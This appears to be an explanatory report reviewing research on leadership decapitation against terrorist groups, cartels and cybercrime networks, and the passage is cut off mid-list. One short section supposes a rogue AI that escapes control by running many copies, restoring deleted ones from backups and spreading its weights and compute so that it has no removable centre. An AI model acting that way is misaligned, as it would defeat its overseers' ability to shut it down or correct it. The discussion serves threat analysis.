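# Removing leaders from terrorist groups, cartels, cybercrime groups and copyable AI systems

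## What removing a leader is meant to achieve

Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing a group's leader to weaken or end the group. Governments use it against terrorist organisations, insurgencies and criminal gangs. Against drug cartels it is usually called the kingpin strategy. Jenna Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), counted 1,276 arrests and killings of terrorist leaders between 1970 and 2016. In June 2026 a US strike killed Héctor Guerrero, the accused leader of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. McCoy (2026), in *In killing gang leader, Trump brings war-on-terror tactics to Latin America*, noted that the United States had more often used such strikes against Islamist militants in the Middle East.

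At a summit that March, President Trump described a missile going into a living room and said, "That's the end of that cartel person." Removing one person does not necessarily end the cartel. After Mexico captured the drug lord Fausto Isidro Meza Flores in November, The Wall Street Journal's *Mexico Took Down a Top Drug Kingpin. Can It Dismantle His Cartel?* (2026) called such raids tactical victories over groups that remain deeply embedded in Mexican politics, society and the local economy.

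Researchers define "leader" differently. Johnston's study of insurgencies, *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), covers only the most powerful figure or figures in each organisation, because outsiders can rarely tell the lower ranks of a secret group apart. Jordan's data also include the tier just below the top. The choice affects the results, because Jordan found that removing the top leader reduced a group's activity more than removing people from the next tier did, according to Miller's (2023) review of *Leadership Decapitation*.

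### How a removal could work

The simplest mechanism is incapacitation, which means making the offender physically unable to do harm. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) sets out the simple formula criminologists use to measure it. If a person commits λ crimes a year and spends T years in prison, prison averts λ × T crimes. The formula assumes that nobody replaces the prisoner and that his partners do not carry on without him. Both assumptions are doubtful for organised groups. Researchers have recognised from the start that jailing drug dealers does little to reduce drug sales, because new dealers replace them. Ignoring partners may inflate estimates of the benefit by more than a third.

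The sum is misleading for a leader in another way, because the head of a cartel may commit few crimes himself and most of the harm comes from the people he directs. A government therefore hopes to incapacitate the group by removing its leader, and the gain depends on how much worse the others perform without him. According to Johnston, the supply of skilled commanders could shrink, planning and training could stall, and the remaining fighters could go on the defensive.

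Deterrence prevents harm through fear of a penalty. Specific deterrence acts on the person punished, and general deterrence acts on others who might do the same. Specific deterrence hardly matters here, because a dead leader has no future conduct to change and states seldom release a captured kingpin. Specific deterrence is weak even for ordinary offenders. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) cites a review which found that prison either had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with penalties outside prison.

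General deterrence is a more serious aim. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) lists deterring others from taking power among the purposes of decapitation. Johnston adds that a successful operation can signal to recruits and rising commanders that the government is strong and well informed. According to the National Institute of Justice, the chance of being caught deters ordinary offenders far more than the severity of the punishment. If that carries over to militant commanders, a steady run of removals that makes a leader's tenure look short should frighten successors more than one spectacular raid.

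Deterrence may not carry over fully. Price himself observes that in groups run for profit, the money usually attracts a stream of successors even when leading is extremely dangerous. A leader's death may also provoke revenge. And deterrence requires an adversary that weighs penalties, which software may not do.

A third mechanism is disorder during the succession. The new leader may lack the old one's contacts, knowledge or authority, and rivals may contest the post. *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt as arrests and leadership battles reshape their ranks* (Verza, 2026) describes two recent cases. After US authorities arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada in July 2024, the Sinaloa Cartel fell into an internal war that was still going on in November 2026. A year and a half after that arrest, the Mexican army killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, "El Mencho", who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel.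 The violent response reached 20 states and left more than 70 people dead, but it lasted only a few days. The succession took longer to settle, and in July *The InSight Take* (Bonello, Dittmar and colleagues, 2026) was still discussing how messy it was. Such disorder is hard to evaluate because the fighting that weakens a cartel also kills people who have nothing to do with it.

Trying to remove a leader can hinder a group even before the leader is killed or imprisoned. Osama bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri, his successor as head of al-Qaeda, lived in hiding and communicated largely by courier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Do Targeted Killings Weaken Terrorist Groups?* argues that this slowed the organisation's operations and made its plots easier to disrupt.

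The last mechanism is gaining information about the group. Johnston recounts that Italian authorities used intelligence from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle what was left of it. Two of Zambada's sons are now cooperating with US authorities. A killing can also yield information if soldiers reach the site. After shooting bin Laden in 2011, the American team spent about twenty minutes collecting flash drives, discs and computer hardware. Jordan notes that the files showed he had been far more involved in operations than analysts had assumed.

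A strike can also destroy a source of intelligence. In *No Silver Bullets*, the expert roundtable introduced by Tankel, Colin Clarke says that what a leader under surveillance reveals about the group may be worth more than his removal, a trade-off that intelligence officers call "intel gain-loss". A missile fired from a distance loses further intelligence because it leaves no prisoner to question and often no papers to read.

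Governments also remove leaders for reasons unrelated to these mechanisms. Jordan points out that the tactic is visible, reassures a frightened public and satisfies a sense of justice. A removal can do all of this without changing the group much.

### Four kinds of adversary

According to Price, decapitation works only if the leader matters to the group's success and succession is difficult. A group that fully meets both conditions has a removable centre, meaning a person or component whose loss would stop the whole group from working. Many groups have an important leader but no removable centre.

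Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, explains how that comes about. Terrorist leaders supply inspiration, operational direction, or both. As a group grows, texts, videos and rituals can come to supply the inspiration without the leader, and departments or local cells can take over the direction. By then, even repeated strikes on the leadership remove little that the group depends on. It is therefore useful to classify adversaries by what holds them together, which gives four kinds.

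Command holds a hierarchy together, with orders going down and money and reports coming up. A hierarchy may have a centre that can be removed, especially when it is small and new and its founder makes the decisions himself. Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, found that the groups that ended through decapitation tended to be hierarchical, young, built on a cult of personality and without a viable successor. One of her examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara. A hierarchy can also spread command over several people, as Hezbollah does with its secretary general, governing council, and separate divisions for fighting, social programmes and politics. Freeman argues that such a bureaucracy still has a central authority, but no single member of it is critical.

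**A network of affiliates.** An affiliate is an independent partner who uses a group's name, tools or services, in criminal networks usually in return for a share of the proceeds. Mutual advantage, and sometimes a shared cause, holds the network together. Al-Qaeda became such a network, and Clarke observes that bin Laden's death had little impact on its affiliates in the Sahel. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, often works the same way, with developers providing the software and affiliates carrying out the break-ins. The centre of such a network may be a server rather than a person. If the centre is removed, affiliates can lose a brand, a toolkit or a payment system, but they keep their own skills and can look for another supplier.

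The members of a **leaderless movement** share only an ideology. They take no orders, have no common funds and often don't know one another. Freeman cites the Animal Liberation Front, which preaches "leaderless resistance", and Clarke cites white supremacist extremists in the United States. Because there is no centre to remove, arresting one member stops only that member, and the texts that inspired him stay in circulation.

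**A system made of copies.** A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of any person or institution responsible for it, could in principle consist of many copies and restore deleted ones from backups. Shared weights hold such a system together, along with any records and messages the copies exchange.

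The copies might well organise themselves into a hierarchy, with one of them assigning tasks. Removing that one would still achieve little, because any other copy has the same abilities and can take over. The lead copy would lack most of what makes a human leader hard to replace, such as charisma or know-how he kept to himself, unless it held records that no other copy or backup had. The removable centre might instead be something all the copies need: the specialised hardware and electricity they run on (compute), the place where the weights are stored, or an account used to pay the bills. If the weights are stored in many places and the hardware has many owners, there may be no centre at all.

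Real adversaries mix these types. Al-Qaeda has had a central command, affiliates, and sympathisers who acted in its name without ever meeting a member.

### What counts as success

In a 2020 interview for the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Leadership Targeting and Drones*, Jordan complained that the official aim to "degrade and defeat" a group becomes essentially meaningless unless policymakers are clear about what they are trying to do. Four outcomes do most of the work in research and in policy:

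- **The group's survival.** Does it still exist after a given time? Price used this measure, on the ground that counts of attacks capture only short-term effects.
- **The number of attacks.** Analysts compare the frequency before and after a removal. The difficulty is attribution: 36 per cent of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, carry no known group's name, according to Price.
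- **Deaths.** These may rise while attacks fall, if the remaining attacks are deadlier.
- **The volume of the illegal trade.** For cartels and cybercriminals this is often the reason for acting at all, and it is the hardest to observe. The National Research Council notes that the United States has no national series on the overall level of drug crime.

Johnston, whose subject was civil war, added two more: whether the war ended and whether the government won it.

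Arrests and seizures measure effort, but they are tempting substitutes for measures of results because police can count them. In the mid-1990s, police made 94 drug arrests in three months at one street corner in Milwaukee. The cases were easy to prosecute, but the drug market there "continued to thrive", according to an account quoted by the National Research Council. The same problem has returned with the present campaign in Latin America, and *Beyond Body Counts and Seizures* (Hummel, 2026) discusses which metrics to use against the cartels.

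Any of the four measures can also mislead if crime moves to another group, place or method after enforcement instead of stopping, which is called displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. The Center uses the word only for changes made by the same offenders, and calls it replacement when new people take their place. For organised groups, this report uses the terms slightly differently, counting it as displacement when a rival cartel takes over a smuggling route and as replacement when a cartel refills its own posts.

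Displacement does not necessarily cancel out a fall in crime. If a district has 100 fewer crimes and its neighbour has 50 more, the net reduction is 50. But displacement can make matters worse if the new crimes are more serious or fall on more vulnerable people. Sometimes crime instead falls in nearby places that police did not target.

The measures can diverge widely. Suppose a cartel ships 10 tonnes of cocaine a month and its gunmen kill 30 people a month. On 1 January police arrest its boss. Shipments drop to 6 tonnes in January and February. By March the cartel has split into three gangs. None uses the old name, and together they ship 10 tonnes a month again. They fight over the routes, and from January to June there are 50 killings a month.

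The arrest succeeds completely on survival, because the cartel is gone. It fails badly on deaths, which rise from 180 in the six months before the arrest to 300 in the six months after. The trade falls by 13 per cent over the same period, from 60 tonnes to 52, but the reduction has disappeared by the end. An official who stopped counting at the end of February would have reported a fall of 40 per cent. The reverse pattern is just as possible. If a terrorist group keeps its name for a decade but never again manages a serious attack, removing its leader has failed by the first measure and succeeded by the third.

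### Where the main views part

Price and Johnston argue that leaders of violent, secret groups are hard to replace, so removing them shortens the group's life or helps the government win. Jordan argues that established organisations with a bureaucracy and popular support outlive their leaders, and may attack more often after losing one. Another view, prominent in cybercrime policing, is that the state should target the money, trust among members, and servers that a group depends on, using takedowns to seize or disable the servers. Clarke similarly considers terrorists' supply lines a better target than their commanders. The newest view is that an AI able to copy itself can't be arrested or punished at all, because it has no body to lock up and no leader to remove.

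Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how hard it is for different groups to replace a leader, whether the violence that follows a removal dies down or spreads, and whether a group or system can restore what it loses faster than the authorities can take it away. For adversaries with no leader worth removing, the question is whether they still share a scarce component that the authorities can reach.

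People can disagree about the effect of the same event because they measure different things. Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path insurgency, in 1992. Johnston writes that the capture crippled the group's bid for power, but Jordan, who tracks the group's activity, dates its significant decline to the arrest of a later leader in 1999.

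## The view that leaders are hard to replace and removing them works

In early 2012 most scholars who had studied leadership decapitation thought it useless or harmful. Jordan had called it "a misguided strategy" in an earlier article. That spring the journal *International Security* published two articles that argued the opposite. Price, then a US Army major, wrote about terrorist groups, and Johnston, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote about insurgencies. Both criticized earlier researchers for counting a removal as a failure unless the group collapsed quickly.

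### Why succession should be hard

Price compares terrorist leaders with chief executives. Researchers have struggled to show that changing the chief executive makes much difference to a company, partly because regulators, markets and company customs limit what the executive can do. A terrorist leader usually answers to no board or regulator and can shape everything from the group's structure to the pace of its attacks, so his loss should matter more. Price also argues that terrorist groups are violent, clandestine and values-based, and that each of these traits makes a leader harder to replace.

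The shared danger of violence binds members together, and very close-knit organisations tend to become unstable when the leader changes. A manager can rely on his job title, but a leader who asks others to kill and perhaps die has to inspire them. His group also has no legal standing to give him authority, so he depends on charisma, which his deputy may not have.

Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works, since the police could use the documents to destroy it. Leaders in hiding also tend towards paranoia, and paranoid leaders don't train successors, because a deputy who knows how to run the group could take it over. Abu Nidal, who headed a Palestinian group, once ordered the murder of 170 followers in a single night because he suspected them of treason. Members deep in hiding may depend on the leader for all their news, which discourages dissent and makes it harder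 for the group to learn.

The values-based trait separates terrorists from drug traffickers. Price borrows the historian James MacGregor Burns's distinction between transactional leaders, who exchange rewards for work, and transformational leaders, who change what their followers believe and persuade them to make sacrifices. Money can attract a new cartel boss, but a terrorist group needs someone who can make the cause convincing. Sometimes the founder invented the cause, as Asahara did at Aum Shinrikyo. His doctrine combined Indian and Tibetan Buddhism with Christian ideas about the apocalypse and New Age medicine, and followers needed him to explain it. The sect lost more than 90 per cent of its members during the 1990s, the decade of his arrest. After West Germany jailed Andreas Baader of the left-wing Red Army Faction, his successors may have been better organisers but never gained the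 same control.

In Fair Observer's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* (2012), Price wrote that any one of these traits alone is unlikely to cripple an organisation that loses its leader. An organisation is vulnerable when it has all three.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that Price never clearly defines "charisma" or "values-based". If every terrorist group is values-based, they should all be fragile, and the theory can't explain why some outlive their leaders. Some groups pay their members, and al-Qaeda in Iraq developed a bureaucracy despite the risk to its security. Price partly answers this by allowing that a group can achieve what the sociologist Max Weber called the routinisation of charisma, in which authority passes from the person to the office. A young group has had little time to do this, so the theory implies that removing a leader early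 should do the most damage, which Price could check with his data.

### How much sooner groups end

Price assembled 207 groups from 65 countries that were active at some time between 1970 and 2008. He wanted to exclude trivial cases such as the Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the German interior ministry. A group therefore needed either at least four attacks, one or more of them fatal, or a place on a major power's list of terrorist organisations. He dated a group's start from its first attack and its end from its last, provided that two years then passed without violence. His data include 204 killings or captures of top leaders and 95 other leadership changes, such as expulsions, resignations and natural deaths.

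According to Price's table, 93 of the 131 groups that had a leader killed or captured had ended by 2008 (71 per cent), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58 per cent). The modest difference between these shares is misleading because a group that lasts thirty years has far more chances to lose a leader than one that folds after two, so durable groups are overrepresented among those that lost one.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments, avoids this problem by working year by year. The researcher takes the groups still active at a given age and compares those that have lost a leader with those that have not, to see what share of each ends that year. A group that was still active in 2008 counts for the years it had existed, so nobody has to guess when it will end. The method also adjusts for other differences between groups, such as whether they had allies or how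 rich the state they fought was. It produces a hazard ratio, where 1 means that losing a leader makes no difference to the rate at which groups end and 2 means that it doubles the rate.

Price found ratios between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he assumed that the effect of a removal lasted one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. If 5 in every 100 groups with their leaders in place ended in a given year, roughly 18 to 33 in every 100 similar groups that had lost a leader would end. The article prints no margins of error for these ratios and refers readers to more detailed results online.

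The effect shrinks as the group ages. Killing or capturing the leader in a group's first year makes the group 8.8 times as likely to end. Price's equation for the ratio at *t* years is e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*), which gives about 4.2 at ten years. He concludes that a removal may have no effect after about twenty years, although his equation still gives a ratio of 2 at that age and falls to 1 only at about thirty years. He is presumably more cautious because few groups live that long, which makes the estimate imprecise.

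Several of Price's other results contradicted common assumptions. Large groups lasted no longer than small ones, and it made no clear difference whether the state killed or captured the leader. Religious groups usually lasted longer than nationalist ones but were almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader. Price attributes this to the leader's role in interpreting the faith.

Badly run groups may be more likely both to lose their leaders and to fall apart, so the removal may not be the cause. Price tested this with leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which can happen in well-run and badly run groups alike. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times as likely to end. This is the article's best evidence that leaders themselves matter, but he had at most 16 such deaths, and the result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.07). Groups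 also ended sooner after a leader resigned or was thrown out by his own followers. Price infers that states could achieve similar results without violence by setting factions against each other. But the same pattern would appear if groups already in trouble were more likely to change their leaders.

Even in Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups, or 30 per cent, ended within two years of losing a leader. Another 53 ended later, and 38 were still active in 2008. Jordan argued that if a group declines ten years after its leader's death, something else may well be responsible.

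### Attempts that failed by luck

Governments tend to go after insurgent leaders when the government is already close to winning or losing, so a victory after a leader's death may have been coming anyway. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, an American team infiltrated the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee. Villa drank at least half of it but became only mildly ill.

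Johnston used news reports on 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003 to identify 118 attempts to remove top leaders, of which 46 succeeded. He then compared the years in which a government removed a leader with the years in which it tried and failed. The two sets of years were similar in terrain and in the government's wealth, level of democracy and military strength. Only population differed noticeably. Whether failed attempts make a fair comparison is still disputed.

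The table gives his estimates of the difference success made in the same year. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from his standard errors. The second column of results adds controls for the region and the type of attempt, such as a bombing or a raid.

| Outcome | Basic comparison | With added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign ends | 27 points more likely (12 to 43) | 26 points more likely (8 to 44) |
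| Government wins | 32 points more likely (18 to 46) | 31 points more likely (15 to 47) |
| Deaths in the conflict | 54% fewer (82% fewer to 21% more) | 86% fewer (94% to 69% fewer) |
| Insurgent attacks | 24% more (52% fewer to 217% more) | 52% fewer (75% to 8% fewer) |

In an average year about 9 per cent of the campaigns ended and governments won about 5 per cent, so a gain of around 30 percentage points from removing a leader is large. The estimates hardly change when Johnston adds controls, but their ranges are wide enough to include both a modest benefit and a very large one.

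The evidence on violence is weaker. Deaths and attacks fell by statistically significant amounts only with the added controls, not in the basic comparison. Johnston describes the basic estimate for attacks as a small decrease, but his table shows a small increase. The estimate is too imprecise to mean much either way.

A gap between success and failure could also arise because failed raids make matters worse, for example by angering civilians. Johnston checked this by comparing years with successful removals and years with failed attempts to similar years in which the government made no attempt. Successful removals still raised the chance of victory by about 29 percentage points, while failed attempts lowered it by about 2, which is indistinguishable from zero. He took this as evidence against the common warning that attacks on leaders backfire. He also doubts the idea that a dead leader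 becomes a martyr, because it assumes that his followers loved him, and followers sometimes tell the government where to find him. Jordan answered that a few angry people are enough to carry out a revenge attack, and that a group may retaliate for the practical purpose of showing that it still can.

Johnston found no sign that a group's aims changed the effect of removing its leader. The results were similar for communist, separatist and Islamist insurgencies, though he had only ten removals of Islamist leaders. He found a larger effect in longer campaigns, while Price found a larger effect on younger groups. In Johnston's data, a removal raised the government's chance of victory by 28 percentage points in campaigns of up to ten years and by 46 points in longer ones, perhaps because it broke the morale of tired fighters. The second figure comes from only 27 observations. Jordan, whose data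 agree with Price's, suspected that dividing the older groups more finely would have changed Johnston's result.

### The capture of Abimael Guzmán

Supporters of removing leaders cite the Shining Path more than almost any other case. Guzmán, a philosophy professor, founded the Maoist group in the late 1960s and launched a war to overthrow the Peruvian state in 1980, according to COHA's *The Rise and Fall of Shining Path*. The rebellion and the government's response killed an estimated 70,000 people. After the police captured Guzmán in 1992, thousands of fighters surrendered and only a smaller faction fought on, according to The World's *Shining Path defeated, leader says* (2016).

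The case fits Price's theory closely. Guzmán had built the ideology himself. He feared a coup so much that, in a description Price quotes, he surrounded himself with female lieutenants "but readied none to command in his absence". Once he was gone, nobody had the standing or the preparation to take over.

Jordan argues instead that the Shining Path withstood Guzmán's arrest in 1992 because it had a bureaucratic structure and a great deal of support in the communities where it operated. Its members had also absorbed his interpretation of Marxism so thoroughly that the doctrine no longer depended on him. By the time the authorities caught his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999, the group had lost many members and its structure had badly weakened. On her reading, weak organisation and lost support explain the decline better than the loss of either man, and Ramírez's arrest mattered because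 the group was already failing.

Other accounts support parts of this. Colby (2021), in *Toward Successful COIN*, attributes the Shining Path's rapid decline to the arrest and several other causes: Peruvians could take part in ordinary politics, rural people supported the military, and the group had alienated the population. *Las operaciones Chavín de Huántar y Cerco* (2026), an article on Peru's military victory, links the end of the nationwide armed conflict to operations in 1997 and 1999.

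If the group was strong and no longer needed Guzmán, as Jordan argues, it is hard to see why thousands of its fighters gave up after his capture. The surrenders suggest that he mattered a good deal. But the other causes were at work in the same war, and one case can't show how the group would have fared with Guzmán free. His capture probably contributed to the group's steep decline, but it didn't end the group. The Shining Path was still fighting in 1999, so it can't be one of the 40 groups in Price's data that ended within two years.

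Guzmán's capture by police is the best-known success, but it is also an awkward example for Johnston, who found no reliable effect from capturing leaders. When he separated killings from captures, killing a leader raised the chance of government victory by 37 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by only 7, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

The Shining Path's later history offers a better comparison because two of its branches faced the same state. Americas Quarterly reported that the branch in the Upper Huallaga valley effectively collapsed after its leader was captured in 2012. When two commanders of the southern branch died, the magazine saw little risk of a leadership vacuum because several other key leaders remained. This supports Price's starting principle that removing a leader does the most harm to a group when nobody is ready to take over. It also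 shows that a terrorist group's leaders are not always hard to replace.

### The limits Price and Johnston accept

Neither man claims that killing or capturing a leader is enough. Johnston warns that other factors will matter greatly in most campaigns and recommends removals as one part of a larger strategy. He also cautions against applying his results to the Islamist insurgencies that followed the attacks of September 2001, because his data include none of them. *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, his Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, repeats that the tactic is "not a silver bullet".

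Price compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which can be worthwhile despite unpleasant short-term effects. He advises governments to target leaders early in a group's life and to move resources elsewhere as the group approaches twenty years old. Al-Qaeda had passed that age by 2011, so he expected bin Laden's death to make its end more likely, but by much less than if he had died in the group's early years.

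He also confines his finding to terrorist groups. He wrote in Fair Observer that decapitation has largely failed against state regimes and drug cartels. Cartels are violent and clandestine but not values-based. He cites a leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection, which concluded that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. A joint US and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, but it did not do catastrophic damage to the cocaine industry.

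## The view that organisations outlive their leaders

Price made an exception for cartels because their profits attract new bosses. Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks many terrorist groups can replace their leaders too. She told the Irregular Warfare Initiative that when she began graduate school, just after the attacks of September 2001, people tended to assume that a group couldn't function once its leader was dead or in prison.

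### What lets a group survive

In Jordan's 2019 book, a group's resilience depends on its bureaucracy, its popular support and its ideology.

A terrorist group has a bureaucracy if it divides work among people with set responsibilities and follows rules, including rules for choosing a new leader. If the leader dies, the people who handle money, recruits and weapons still know their jobs, and members have a reason to obey whoever takes over the post. Jordan found that the hardest groups to weaken had a bureaucracy at the top and local units that could operate on their own.

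In *Leadership Targeting*, a review of Jordan's book, Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College supported her argument with the case of the group that became the Islamic State (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021). In June 2006 a US air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The strike rid the group of a controversial foreigner, and Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat, replaced him. The group began to standardise its choice of leaders, requiring religious credentials, a record of service and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a later leader, met the same requirements. After he died in a US raid in 2019, the group hid his successor's real identity, yet none of its provinces withdrew its allegiance.

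Popular support gives a group recruits, money, hiding places, forged passports and information. Killing a leader can increase this support. Israel killed two Hamas leaders, Ahmad Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. Jordan (2011) argues in *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death* that such killings disrupted Hamas only briefly and that the outrage won it more Palestinian support. Hamas won the legislative elections in 2006, but it also ran schools and social services, so nobody can say how many votes the killings brought. Jordan admits that support is hard to measure statistically, and this part of her theory rests mainly on case studies.

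Ideology protects a group if people can learn it without the leader, which Aum Shinrikyo's followers could not do. Religious and separatist beliefs usually come from a community that existed before the group. Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, an Islamic State spokesman, made a similar point when he told Americans that taking the group's cities would not defeat it, and that they would first have to remove the Koran from Muslims' hearts. This was propaganda, but the group kept recruiting and attacking in the months after an air strike killed him in 2016.

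Jordan found that small, young and non-religious groups were the easiest to destroy. She then developed the theory to explain that pattern, so the same data can't serve as an independent test of it.

### What Jordan's data show

Jordan's 2009 article, *When Heads Roll*, covered 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. Of the groups that had lost a leader, 53 per cent collapsed, compared with 70 per cent of those that had not. The table shows how this gap varied. Jordan calls groups "ideological" if they follow a doctrine such as Marxism, fascism or white supremacy. She gives the differences as percentages, but the overall figures indicate that she means percentage points.

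| Groups compared | How much less often groups collapsed if they had lost a leader |
|---|---|
| All groups | 17 points |
| Active for less than 20 years | 7 points |
| Active for 20 to 30 years | 20 points |
| 500 to 1,000 members | 46 points |
| Religious | 15 points |
| Ideological | 7 points |

Groups less than ten years old and groups with fewer than 100 members were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader. No group that had been active for more than forty years did so.

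These figures don't show that removing a leader helps a group to survive. They share the bias towards long-lived groups that distorts Price's simple percentages. Comparing groups of similar age reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Price's percentages suggest that removing a leader makes a group less likely to survive, so the two sets of data disagree even before adjustment.

Jordan's 2019 book drew on more cases, from about 180 groups, and reached the more moderate conclusion that losing a leader had no statistically significant effect on how long a group survived. She couldn't distinguish any effect from chance, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

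Jordan found clearer differences in what groups did after losing a leader. Groups that were large, old, Islamist or separatist were less likely to decline than others, and the most active groups became more active. In the first year, Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as other groups to resume attacks. Groups declined more often in richer and more autocratic countries. Whether the government killed or arrested the leader made little difference. Price agrees with her about age and about killing versus capture, but he found that losing a leader did more damage to religious groups.

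Megan Stewart of American University, another of the book's reviewers, suggests that Islamist and separatist groups are instead resilient because governments target them more often, which gives them more practice at surviving. Most of the removals in Jordan's data happened to nine organisations, although Jordan left those nine out of many of her calculations. The Islamic State's history supports Stewart's explanation, since the group worked out its succession rules after losing Zarqawi, when it feared losing more leaders. If she is right, governments may be teaching groups to survive, and other groups can copy the methods.

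Whiteside agrees with Jordan's main conclusion but disputes one of her counts. Jordan lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, using the Global Terrorism Database. Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the movement published that year, and over 90 per cent of the statements in his collection claimed at least one attack. With so many attacks missing, her figures can't show whether this group became more or less violent after Zarqawi's death.

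### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

Al-Qaeda was founded in 1988 and lost its base in Afghanistan after the American invasion of 2001. Its leaders went into hiding and increasingly let regional groups run their own campaigns under the al-Qaeda name. The most important included al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, in North Africa, and al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, based in Yemen. Middle managers kept the leadership in contact with the fighters. Jordan calls the result a "meta-organization", made up of independent groups and individuals with the same goals.

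The affiliates at first concentrated on local enemies. But the Yemeni branch tried to blow up an American airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and plotted to bomb cargo planes in 2010. Destroying the leadership in Pakistan would still have left a branch trying to attack the United States.

This freedom also caused problems for bin Laden. Some affiliates fought local and sectarian wars in which most of the dead were Muslim civilians, and this damaged al-Qaeda's reputation among the people it wanted to win over.

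When American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, Jordan predicted that his death was unlikely to be a significant blow to al-Qaeda. The group was religious, more than twenty years old and probably had over 500 members, so her 2009 results suggested that it would survive. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) reached the same conclusion from the group's bureaucracy and popular support. She was right that al-Qaeda would survive. Ayman al-Zawahiri took over in June 2011, and the group continued to gain affiliates. It also survived Zawahiri's death in an American drone strike in 2022.

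Bin Laden's death did make some difference. Al-Qaeda lost a leader who was still advising on operations and strategy, and Zawahiri struggled to inspire the same loyalty. Clarke wonders whether bin Laden could have prevented the split that led to the Islamic State. Nobody can know, but if so, killing him helped create a rival that was more powerful than al-Qaeda for several years.

Osama bin Laden's death can't explain why al-Qaeda stopped carrying out very large attacks in the West. According to INSS, an Israeli research institute, the group had failed to carry one out since 2005, six years before he died.

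### Weakening a group that survives

Several researchers who discuss Jordan's work think that judging the removal of leaders by whether the group survives is too demanding a test. Whiteside sees value in removing leaders if governments expect less from it. Asfandyar Mir, who studied American drone strikes while at Stanford, told the Irregular Warfare Initiative that governments should think about managing such groups, because the conflict is unlikely to end in outright victory or defeat.

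The drone campaign in Pakistan provides the best evidence for this view. Loidolt (2022), in *Were Drone Strikes Effective*, studied al-Qaeda leaders' letters to each other, which American forces had taken from bin Laden's house. He concluded that the strikes lowered the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, forced it to communicate less and eventually drove it out of its refuge in the tribal regions. But the damage took years of sustained pressure and was sometimes incomplete.

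Mir found that al-Qaeda and its ally the Pakistani Taliban suffered badly after the United States expanded the campaign in 2008. Much of the damage came from fear, which led members to stop moving and communicating freely, suspect one another of spying, and desert. Civilian deaths deeply angered local people, but Mir saw little sign that the anger brought the groups more recruits, as Jordan's account of Hamas might suggest it would. He attributes the results to the United States' mass surveillance of the local population and its ability to strike before intelligence went out of date, a combination few governments could match.

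Jordan's 2014 article seems to contradict this. Techdirt's *Study Shows US Government's Drone Killing Strategy Is Having Zero Impact* (2014) reported her finding that the strikes had not reduced the number of al-Qaeda attacks. Both results could be true if the affiliates kept attacking while the leadership in Pakistan declined. Most of the strikes also killed lower-ranking members, so even a successful drone campaign would be only partial evidence that removing leaders works.

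Jordan has also warned against settling for wounding a group. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), she noted that the survivors may become more lethal as younger and more radical leaders take over. But she writes that killing Hamas leaders may have made the group's attacks less deadly, even though they became more frequent. Much depends on the successor. Clarke suggested in 2021 that it could make sense to leave Zawahiri alive if American analysts agreed that he was completely ineffective.

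### Movements without leaders

Some extremists have tried to avoid the problem by having no leader. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan organiser from Texas, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Leaderless Resistance*, published in 1983 and again in 1992. He took the idea from Ulius Amoss, a former American intelligence officer who had proposed it in the early 1960s as a way to resist a communist takeover.

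Beam argued that a pyramid-shaped organisation is easy for the government to destroy, because one informer can expose the people above and below him, and that secret cells don't solve the problem if they report to a headquarters. He wanted individuals and tiny groups to act without reporting to anyone. He expected them to react to events in similar ways without orders, because they would read the same newspapers and leaflets and share the same outlook.

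Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, described something similar among Islamists in *Leaderless Jihad* (2008). He argued that the main threat to the West had shifted from al-Qaeda's leaders to groups of friends who radicalised one another, found encouragement online and often never met anyone from al-Qaeda. The terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman replied that Sageman was underestimating the leadership, and files from bin Laden's house later supported Hoffman on this point. But Sageman was right that people could attack in al-Qaeda's name without joining it.

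A movement like this gives up a good deal in return for its safety:

- **Training.** Beam accepted that each person would have to acquire the necessary skills alone. A beginner has no instructor to correct his mistakes, and each new cell has to learn what others already know.
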